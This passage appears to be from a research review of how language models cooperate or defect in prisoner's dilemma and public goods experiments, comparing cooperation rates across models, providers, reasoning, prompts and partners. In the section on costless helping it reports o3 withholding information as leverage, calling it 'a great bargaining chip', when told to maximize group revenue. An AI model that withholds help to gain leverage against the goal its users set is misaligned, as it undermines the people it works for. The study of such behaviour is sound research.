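Cooperation fell in every row, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated, even when reasoning gave it the same chance to find the argument for defection. Only the Claude row compares the same model with and without reasoning. The other rows compare separate models. Li and Shirado assume these share much of their training, but some of the difference may come from other changes the provider made.

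They then put GPT-4o and o1, the stronger model on abstract reasoning tasks, together in groups of four for ten rounds, without telling them how long the game would last. The more o1 players a group contained, the less the group earned. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 that four players can gain from ten rounds of full cooperation, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 finished ahead of GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, and o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate fell from about 58 percent to below 50.

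### Defection without reasoning

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested newer models in one-shot games and found that reasoning no longer made much difference. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the small open model Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other's price. Each model played against every other model and a copy of itself.

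All the models except GPT-4o almost always defected, including Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning. The players' combined payoff was only 7 percent of the way from universal defection to full cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports the same pattern in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where eight of nine models defected essentially every time and GPT-4o was again the exception. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that providers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. A model could then have learned the conclusion that it should defect without needing to work through the argument. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

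GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game, and this lowered its payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection earned each player 1 point, GPT-4o averaged 0.72 and the others between 1.06 and 1.28. Compared with mutual defection, this is a payoff transfer from GPT-4o, the oldest model, to the newer ones.

The same GPT-4o had cooperated in about 95 percent of Li and Shirado's trials. The difference can't come from the incentive to free-ride, because a contributor gets back half of what it puts in in both public goods games. But the prompts differed considerably. Li and Shirado gave the model no objective and told it that everything else, including the best strategy and any future interaction, was uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own total points. They also had GPT-4o reason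 before answering, which brought its contributions down to about a third in Li and Shirado's test. Finally, they let models submit a probability for each option, which GPT-4o sometimes used to "stay unpredictable" even after identifying one option as always better.

A model told to maximize its own points is following that instruction correctly when it defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so its defection is little evidence of how it would act without the instruction. The instruction is probably realistic for predicting how agents will behave in trade, however, since people who send an agent to buy or sell will usually want it to get them the best deal.

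### Twenty-five models in repeated games

Affonso provides the broadest evidence that capability does not predict cooperation. He had 25 models from seven providers play 38 games, in which they made 826,990 decisions. He classes ten of the games as cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three of the public goods game, a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only when few others go. The bar game is a crowding problem and hardly a social dilemma. He labeled the options with neutral letters, and most games ran for ten rounds.

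The models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner, with rates between 62 and 85 percent, and scored fairly close together on games that test strategic reasoning. Their cooperation rates varied far more, with GPT-5 Nano lowest and Claude Opus 4.6 highest, so skill at games can't explain much of the difference in cooperation. The table shows the cooperation rates for the three largest providers, excluding two variants with extended reasoning.

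| Provider | Mostly cheaper models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8 | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.6: 71.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5; Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7 |

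Stronger models, as ranked by product tier, mostly cooperated more. Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models cooperated about 30 percentage points more than its budget model, Haiku. Within the GPT-4.1 generation, the cooperation rate rose from 15 percent for Nano to 39 percent for Mini and 54 percent for the full model. GPT-5 Mini cooperated slightly more than GPT-5 Nano.

Whether newer models cooperate less depends on the company, so studying only one company's models can be misleading. Affonso reports that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across releases. This overstates the change a little because it compares a Mini with a Nano, a cheaper tier, but the Minis alone still fell from 50.3 to 38.5 and then to 6.3 percent. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 28.5 and then to 56.8 percent, although Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than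 Gemini 3 Pro.

Reasoning had a large effect in Li and Shirado's experiment but made little difference here. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 39.3 percent with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5 and 26.5 percent. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 percent against 31.0 percent. In Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same two models cooperated in 0 and 3 percent of trials.

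The simplest explanation is that repetition gives a reasoning model a reason to cooperate, since it can foresee that its partner will retaliate if it defects. Affonso's prompts announced the final round, so the models could also have reasoned backward from it to defecting in every round, but several cooperated for most of the game and defected only at the end.

This explanation does not fit every model. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games with fixed and changing partners. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 percent with changing ones, as expected if they cared about retaliation. The language models mostly did not respond this way. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. A model can evidently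 cooperate often in a repeated game even if the repetition has little effect on its choices.

### How much do the opponents and the provider explain?

Affonso's comparison between tiers has a serious flaw because the tiers faced different opponents. All nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, while the sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another and their own copies.

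By his count, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in about 72 percent of the rounds it could respond to, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in about 50 percent. If both models had faced the same mix of cooperation and defection and responded to each as they actually did, the gap between their cooperation rates would shrink from 32 percentage points to between 12 and 17. Perhaps half of the gap between Anthropic's tiers may therefore come from which opponents each model faced, although some of Opus's opponents were repaying its own cooperation.

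The same problem affects Affonso's conclusion that the provider matters most. He gives averages and ranges for each provider but no formal test, and his published rates allow a rough check:

| Models compared | Grouping | Share of variance explained | Average share under random grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | Seven providers | 40% | 25% |
| All 25 | Frontier models against the rest | 36% | 4% |
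| The 16 that also played one another | Seven providers | 26% | 40% |

The last column is needed because dividing a few models into many groups always explains some of the variance, or spread, by chance. Across all 25 models, grouping by provider explains somewhat more variance than chance would, but separating frontier models from the rest explains nearly as much with only two groups. Among the sixteen models that faced comparable opponents, provider explains less than chance would. Its apparent influence therefore comes largely from the four Claude frontier models, which cooperated around 70 percent of the time against fixed strategies. The swings between generations show that a provider's training clearly matters, but the provider's name doesn't predict a model's behavior well without its tier and release.

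### When helping costs nothing

A model that fails to cooperate in a social dilemma may be pursuing its own payoff. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that motive. In its experiment, ten copies of one model work on tasks for 20 rounds, and the prompt tells every agent to maximize the group's revenue. Each task requires four pieces of information that other agents may hold. An agent can ask for a piece, and the holder can send a copy. An agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so sending a copy doesn't change the sender's revenue, and the game isn't a social dilemma.

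A simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed, sending whatever others asked for, and submitting each task as soon as it could. Yadav and colleagues treat that total as the optimum. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent of it, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65, o3-mini 50, DeepSeek-R1 46, GPT-5 Mini 39, Gemini 2.5 Flash 31, o3 17 and GPT-4.1 Mini 6. The correlation between these scores and the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between chat answers, was 0.16. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence of no relationship.

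o3 did much worse than o3-mini, its weaker relative, but a low score can come from unwillingness to share or from incompetence at asking and submitting. Yadav and colleagues separated the two causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When software granted every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the optimum and o3-mini 92, so both were competent at asking and submitting. When software made the requests and the models only answered them, o3 reached 15 percent and o3-mini 17. The two models were therefore nearly equal on the test meant to isolate willingness to share.

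On that measure, o3-mini's score dropped from 50 percent to 17 percent when requests were automatic, although automation should have made its job easier. It answered 95 percent of requests in the ordinary game but only 77 percent when software made them. The number of requests may have confused it, in which case the low score partly reflects an inability to handle them. The private notes that the agents wrote each round also suggest that the results for o3 and o3-mini have different causes. Language about withholding information or using it as leverage appeared in 39 percent of o3's notes, one of which called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", and in 0.1 percent of o3-mini's. A bonus for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, but raised o3-mini's by only a fifth.

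Willingness to share differs by provider much more clearly among these eight models than among Affonso's cheaper ones. With automatic requests, the four OpenAI models reached 15 to 30 percent of the optimum, while the models from Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek all reached at least 70 percent. GPT-4.1 Mini, the best of the OpenAI models on this measure, was the worst of the eight in the full game, where it failed mostly at asking and submitting.

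### Which models to compare

Most experiments test so few models that including or dropping one or two can reverse the result. Studies of the prisoner's dilemma generally find that people cooperate between 20 and 50 percent of the time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that each model it tested either cooperated far more than people do or did not cooperate at all. When models divide like this, the correlation between capability and cooperation depends mostly on how many strong models happen to be in each group.

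Affonso's rates look more evenly spread, probably because he averaged each model over several games and many opponents. His newest models include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which their providers have since replaced. His data give little basis for predicting how cooperative the replacements are, because the trends conflict. OpenAI's Mini models became less cooperative with each generation, but GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3 against the same fixed strategies.

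## Who cooperates and who defects when a larger model meets a smaller one?

When Llama-3-8B plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a model four to nine times its size, both soon defect and keep defecting. The small model wins a few points early on, and the large one ends with about a third of what it earns against a copy of itself. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found this in the most direct test so far of unequal models in a repeated dilemma. The result may not generalize, since in other experiments many small models cooperate and some strong ones defect first.

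### Three large models and one small one

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B with one another, so capability here means parameter count. Each pair played 50 rounds at the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in both seats, with ten repeats of each arrangement. The prompt named the game, and the models gave one-word answers. It mentioned "many rounds" without giving a number, so the models could not justify defection by reasoning backwards from a known last round.

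The three larger models cooperated with one another in every round of every repeat. Every pairing that included Llama-3-8B ended in mutual defection, whichever model was in the first seat.

The published results are distances from the game's only equilibrium, mutual defection. If x and y are the shares of rounds in which the two players cooperate, then in this game

distance = √(2(x² + y²)).

The distance is 2 when both players always cooperate and 0 when neither ever does. Llama-3-8B's games averaged 0.07 with Llama-3-70B and with Qwen2.5-72B, and 0.09 with Qwen2.5-32B. At 0.07, neither player can have cooperated in more than about 5 percent of the 50 rounds, or 2.5 rounds. Each one-sided defection adds 5 points to the payoff gap, so the gap cannot have averaged more than about 12 points.

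These averages don't show the order of moves, but they fit well with a simple game in which both players cooperate in round one, Llama-3-8B defects from round two, and the larger model copies it from round three. That game would give a distance of 0.063. The table compares it with the widest gap that a distance of 0.07 allows, and with what each kind of model earns in its self-pairings.

| Pairing | Larger model | Llama-3-8B | Payoff gap | Lost joint payoff |
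|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of a larger model | 150 each | | 0 | 0 |
| Two copies of Llama-3-8B | | about 52 each | 0 | about 196 |
| Mixed, larger model copies its partner | 51 | 56 | 5 | 193 |
| Mixed, widest gap at 0.07 | 47.5 | 60 | 12.5 | 192.5 |

Compared with the self-pairings, the small model gains between 4 and 8 points and the larger one loses about 100. By the strict definition this is a payoff transfer to the weaker model, but almost none of the points the larger model loses go to the small one. The pair earns about 107 points out of a possible 300.

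The larger models could hardly have done better against Llama-3-8B, which cooperates in about one round in 50 even with a copy of itself. No player can average more than 1 point a round against a constant defector. A larger model that kept cooperating would have finished with about 3 points to Llama-3-8B's 248. By retaliating, the larger models avoided heavy exploitation without lowering their own scores.

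Llama-3-8B scored slightly more than its partner but did badly by Axelrod's test of whether another player in the same position could have scored more. It earned about 90 points less than the 150 it could probably have earned by cooperating, since the larger models cooperated for 50 rounds with any partner that did the same.

### Does one defector spoil a group?

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the small model's defection contagious and describe its effect on "mixed populations". But their games have only two players, so the results show that a defector changes its partner's behavior, not whether that partner would then defect against someone else. A larger model that responds to each partner separately could keep defecting against Llama-3-8B and still cooperate with other partners.

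In some groups, one player can cause a collective loss without changing anyone's behavior. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. Unless the pool reaches 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a probability the experimenters set.

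An equal share is 2 units a round, and six players who all contribute exactly that just reach the 120 needed. If one of them skips the last round, the pool holds 118 and the group fails. At a catastrophe risk of 90 percent, the five who contributed in full can then expect to keep 2 units each instead of 20, and the one who skipped can expect to keep 2.2. Whoever contributes least in this game always finishes ahead of its partners, but here that player loses nearly as much as they do.

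Even a small shortfall could make a group fail when the other members contributed exactly their share, and this often happened in groups that mixed two models. Groups whose other members had contributed more than their share could absorb the shortfall. Huynh and colleagues chose one widely used model per provider and did not rank the models by capability, so their result is not evidence that weaker models are the ones that contribute too little.

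### How much depends on the wording?

The collapse that Llama-3-8B sets off depends on the prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt's wording step by step and had each model play against a copy of itself. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the player in the first seat cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the game and its equilibrium | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
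| Names the game only | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Names neither | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Names neither, payoffs of 11, 7, 3 and 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| As above, with options called Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Llama-3-8B defects when the prompt calls the game a prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates in every round when the prompt omits the name and every payoff is doubled and then raised by one, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran their mixed pairings only with the named game. With the prompt in the fourth row, all four models cooperate so readily with copies of themselves that a mixed pair would probably have no defection to retaliate against.

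Changing the labels to Circle and Square reverses the order of the models, with the smallest now cooperating the most. This new order isn't consistent across other games with neutral labels either. In five of six randomly generated dilemmas, Llama-3-8B cooperated less than Llama-3-70B. It never cooperated less than Qwen2.5-72B, which cooperated in at most 1 percent of rounds. In one dilemma, Llama-3-8B cooperated 95 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-72B not at all. If they behaved the same way when paired, Qwen2.5-72B would exploit the smaller model.

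Models can cooperate even when the options have neutral labels. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, called the options L and R and tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B. In all fifteen pairings, including each model paired with itself, both players cooperated in every round when told the game would last at least ten rounds. These models are newer, and the prompt described the points they would receive but didn't tell them to maximize anything.

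Step-by-step reasoning also weakened cooperation among the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested. Two copies of Llama-3-70B that reasoned before each move defected in practically every round of the named game. They earned about 50 points each, down from 150 without reasoning, so playing Llama-3-8B instead could hardly lower the larger model's score. In the mixed pairings, reasoning weakened both the collapse with the small model and the cooperation between large ones, and results varied widely from run to run.

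Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found what they call a cooperative override inside the models. The intermediate layers lean toward defection and the late layers shift toward cooperation, but in Llama-3-8B the final layer cancels much of that shift. The late shift appears with the words Cooperate and Defect but not with Circle and Square. They also argue that the strength of the final layer's correction matches how the models play when they reason, but this treats Llama-3-70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, when by their own definition it means mutual defection.

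### Are small models generally the defectors?

Llama-3-8B was the only model under 32 billion parameters in the experiment, so its behavior may not be typical of small models. The widest comparison suggests that small models defect more. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* reports a round-robin of about 10,000 games among more than 100 models. Within a series, the smaller models defected more, and this tendency consistently disappeared in the larger ones.

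The benchmark has weaknesses as a test of unequal pairings. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, so each pair met only about twice, too few games to show how any two models play together. It also ranks models by wins, which rewards defection even when it makes both players lose points. Even so, the correlation between defecting and winning was below 0.5, and GLM-4.5 reached the top fifteen while mostly cooperating, often by persuading its partner to settle for a draw. The payoffs are also unusual because two players who inform on each other both get the longest sentence available, so a player who expects the other to inform gains nothing by informing too.

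Llama-3.1-8B almost always defected in that round-robin, whatever it had led its partner to expect. Yet in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* the same model cooperated with its own copy in 94 percent of rounds, over ten-round games at the conventional payoffs. That experiment included nine models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Seven of them cooperated at least 73 percent of the time, and the other two at most 7 percent. Size did not put the models in order even within one series:

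| Qwen3 model, by parameters | Cooperation with its own copy |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0% |
| 8 billion | 100% |
| 14 billion | 85% |
| 32 billion | 95% |

Presumably, the 4-billion-parameter model would undermine a larger partner's cooperation, as Llama-3-8B did, and the 8-billion model would not. But these rates depend heavily on the prompt. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered the 14-billion model's cooperation by 58 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 40. Giving the 8-billion model a self-interested persona eliminated its cooperation, and asking it to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos told all their models to maximize their own payoffs. That instruction also makes other small models defect, so it may explain some of the defection they saw in Llama-3-8B.

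Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, compared older and newer models from two providers. They ran seven tournaments in which language models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each match had a stated probability of ending after each round. The "basic" models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the "advanced" models were GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded.

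| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini, basic | Gemini, advanced | OpenAI, basic | OpenAI, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 75% | not run | 2% | not run | 96% |

At the two lower chances of a match ending, both providers' advanced models cooperated more than their basic ones. But the basic and advanced models never played each other, so the tournaments can't show how an advanced model treats a basic one. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once.

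The last row shows a stronger reason to defect than low capability. Suppose a match continues after each round with probability δ, and the partner responds to any defection by defecting in every later round. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, while defecting from the start earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal when δ is 0.5. If the match has a 75 percent chance of ending after each round (δ = 0.25), defecting earns 5.33 points and cooperating earns 4. If the chance is 25 percent (δ = 0.75), cooperating earns 12 and defecting earns 8.

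Gemini 2.5 Flash's behavior matches this arithmetic. It cooperated in most rounds of the longer games and almost never in the shortest ones, while GPT-4o Mini, the older of the two, cooperated more in the shortest games than in the longer ones. Payne and Alloui-Cros let successful players multiply after each of a tournament's five phases, starting with two copies of each model among 24 players. When games had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o Mini had died out by the third phase, and Gemini 2.5 Flash held 16 of the 24 places in the last phase.

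Gemini averaged 2.21 points a move and GPT-4o Mini averaged 2.17. Small differences decided the outcome because the rules squared each player's relative score before assigning places in the next phase. The population counts therefore make the exploitation look larger than the average scores do.

In longer games, the same models rarely stopped cooperating once both sides had cooperated. One tournament matched Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in games with a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. After a round of mutual cooperation, Claude 3 Haiku defected 1.3 percent of the time, Gemini 0.8 percent and GPT-4o Mini 0.4 percent. The models differed far more after a partner had defected on them. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated again 63 percent of the time, GPT-4o Mini 47 percent and Gemini only 9 percent.

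### Which model defects first?

The earliest large set of mixed pairings, now mostly of historical interest, comes from Akata and colleagues. GPT-4, text-davinci-003, text-davinci-002, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B played a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, a number announced in advance. Each player received 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. When only one defected, the defector received 10 and the cooperator 0. The published scores and defection rates are enough to work out how many rounds of a game ended in each outcome, and usually who defected first.

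GPT-4 scored 83 against text-davinci-003, which scored 23. These totals are possible only if both models cooperated in one round, both defected in one, text-davinci-003 alone defected in one, and GPT-4 alone defected in the other seven. GPT-4 never defected against players that always cooperated, but it never cooperated again after a partner defected once. Text-davinci-003, the weaker model by average score across six families of games, must therefore have defected first and then cooperated for most of the game while GPT-4 kept defecting. When each model played against itself, GPT-4 scored 80 and text-davinci-003 scored 77, so text-davinci-003 scored 54 points lower against GPT-4 than against itself, while GPT-4 scored only 3 points higher.

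Claude 2 also defected first against GPT-4, but it kept defecting and won 68 to 38 in one player position and 63 to 43 in the other. Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 each defected in nine of ten rounds against the two weakest models, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, which never defected. Each of those games ended 98 to 8. GPT-4, the strongest of the five models, always cooperated with those two, and both players earned 80 points in each game. The heaviest exploitation therefore came from mid-ranked models playing weaker ones.

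That result does not depend on Llama 2 being unusually cooperative. *Nicer Than Humans* found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all tended not to defect first in 100-round games against opponents that moved at random, but kept cooperating only when the opponent rarely defected.

GPT-5, the most recent release, was the only one of the newer models Pal and colleagues tested that defected in the ten-round games. When the prompt said there would be exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for nine and defected in the last, against every partner. Against a different model, it earned 32 points and its partner earned 27. Two copies of GPT-5 earn 28 each, and two copies of any of the other models earn 30. Compared with playing a copy of itself, GPT-5 therefore gained 4 points and its partner lost 3, which is a payoff transfer to the stronger model if strength is judged by release date.

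Counting each pair of different models once gives 26 pairings across the three experiments.

| Experiment | Measure of capability | Weaker defects first | Stronger defects first | Neither defects | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Average score in six families of games | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, named game, no reasoning | Parameter count | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
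| Pal and colleagues, known last round | Release date | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

The weaker model defects first in five pairings and the stronger in eight. Three of the five come from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, and all three involve Llama-3-8B. Their published averages don't record which model defected first, so these cases are inferred from Llama-3-8B's tendency to defect. The eight cases in which the stronger model defects first come from only three models: Claude 2, text-davinci-003 and GPT-5. The count gives no reason to expect the weaker model to defect first, because it covers so few models and Affonso found that cooperation varies widely among providers.

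Adding one sentence to the prompt could change the count. Pal and colleagues also asked each model how it would move after every possible outcome of the previous round, then repeated the questions with "Maximize your own number of points" added. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o defected almost regardless of the previous round. GPT-5 still cooperated after some outcomes, and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated until its partner defected. GPT-4o would therefore probably defect against GPT-5 long before the last round if given the instruction.

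## Do models treat a weaker partner as they treat a copy of themselves?

Most language models cooperate at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. In an extreme case, the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated with their own copies in every round and hardly ever with Llama-3-8B. The evidence supports two other explanations for this difference better than it supports favoritism.

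A model might cooperate more with a copy of itself than with a weaker model for three reasons. It may favor its own kind, which requires knowing who its partner is. It may care only whether its partner is likely to choose as it does, which is usually true of a copy but can also be true of a stranger. Or it may follow the same rule with every partner and cooperate less with those that defect more. In the second case, a weak model would fare well if its partner believed that the two of them reason alike. In the third, a weak model that cooperates reliably would fare as well as a copy.

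### One rule with different partners

Tit-for-tat shows how large a difference one rule can produce. Two copies of it cooperate for all ten rounds and earn 30 points each at the conventional payoffs. Suppose tit-for-tat instead meets a partner that cooperates only in rounds 1 and 6.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | D | D | D | D | C | D | D | D | D |
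| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | D | D | D |

Tit-for-tat now cooperates in three rounds out of ten and earns 14 points to its partner's 19. Its cooperation rate has fallen by 70 percentage points, although it applies the same rule in both games and has no information about its partner except the moves.

Real models respond to their partners in a similar way, if less strictly. Affonso measured how often each of 25 models cooperated right after its opponent cooperated and right after its opponent defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after cooperation and 5.1 percent after defection, and the rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 83.6 and 0.3 percent. A model that cooperated in the first round and then followed Haiku's rates would cooperate in about 72 percent of rounds in a ten-round game against a constant cooperator and about 15 percent against a constant defector.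 Only Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less after cooperation (14.3 percent) than after defection (22.2 percent).

Affonso's prompt mentions only "another player", and in the first round a model has no earlier moves to respond to, so its first choice cannot depend on the other player's capability. Any difference between partners in that round is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, even against strategies that always defect. Its cooperation rate fell to 71 percent in the second round, after it had seen one move by its opponent. In later rounds, two partners that make the same moves produce the same prompt, even if one is a copy of the model and the other is a much smaller model.

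Affonso compared self-pairings with cross-pairings for the sixteen mostly cheaper models that played one another. Most of them cooperated with other models about as often as with their own copies, or less often. He concludes that the self-pairing rate is an upper bound on cooperation for most models. In the prisoner's dilemma, models that usually cooperate did so less with partners that often defected.

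This pattern is not evidence of favoritism, because the prompts did not identify the partner. Conditional cooperation is enough to produce it, since a cooperative model meets more cooperation from its copy than from the average other model. The same reasoning predicts that a model that seldom cooperates will cooperate less with its copy than with other models. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, cooperated 35.0 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 5.9 percent after its partner defected. Two copies following that rule would settle at about 8 percent cooperation, while one copy facing a partner that cooperates half the time would cooperate about 20 percent of the time.

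### Telling a model that it is playing itself

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models play differently when told that their partner is a copy of themselves. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B in a 20-round public goods game. Each of the two players received 10 points per round, and each point put into the pool gave both players 0.8 points. In one condition the prompt described the partner as "another AI agent", and in the other it gave the model's own name. That name was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 was playing Qwen3. They also told the models to prioritize collective welfare or their own payoff, or gave neither instruction.

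They ran each combination 100 times, then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. In the first version, the models explained their reasoning before each choice and received a reminder of the partner's name every round. The second version dropped both. The table gives the change in average contribution, in points per round, when the prompt named the model itself. It covers only games in which both players had the same instruction.

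| Model | First version: collective | Neutral | Selfish | Second version: collective | Neutral | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first version, selfish models gave more to a supposed copy and public-spirited models gave less. For every model except Llama 4, contributions already differed by 2 to 3 points in the first round, so the name itself must have affected the choice. But in the second version, most of the differences shrank to half a point or less, and several reversed direction. The constant reminders in the first version may have caused part of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on these reminders and counted seven of them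 in one game.

Long and Teplica also ran games among four real copies of each model. With the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it was told that the others were copies, whereas in the two-player games it had contributed slightly less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference under any instruction. A model's own name can evidently change what it does, but a preference for its own kind should change its behavior in a consistent direction, and these results show no such consistency.

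The selfish players' generosity in the first version makes sense if they expected the partner to choose as they did. A player who contributes a point alone loses 0.2 points. If both players always contribute the same amount, each gains 0.6 points for every point they put in, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. Some models wrote that "we're both AIs with similar reasoning capabilities", though they seldom discussed the partner's identity. This account doesn't explain why models with the collective instruction contributed less.

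### Does a copy matter, or only a partner that chooses alike?

A copy is both the same model and a partner likely to make the same choice, so an experimenter has to separate the two. Za, Panos and Čuhel did this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and varied whether the model could expect its partner to reach the same conclusion. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. Za and colleagues conclude that the apparent self-recognition is an inference about how the partner will choose.

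This is the best evidence against favoritism, because it compares a copy with a stranger while holding the expected correlation equal. But it describes the models as a group, and Za and colleagues also found large differences between model families, some of which responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a player should care about such a correlation. Evidential decision theory treats a player's own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do, so cooperating with a copy makes sense. Causal decision theory considers only the choice's effects. It recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

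*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested how models respond to partners described as more or less similar to them. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt instructed the model to maximize its own points and stated that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours" and that the other agent had the same information. X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each step.

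| Model | Cooperation as the reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | None at 0%, then a sharp switch to full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | None at 0%, then a more gradual rise to full cooperation between 60% and 80% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, with a slow rise |
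| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Highest at 80%, where it cooperates 70% of the time, then down to none |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | None at any level |

One sentence about the partner was enough to take six of the nine from their usual defection in one-shot games to constant cooperation.

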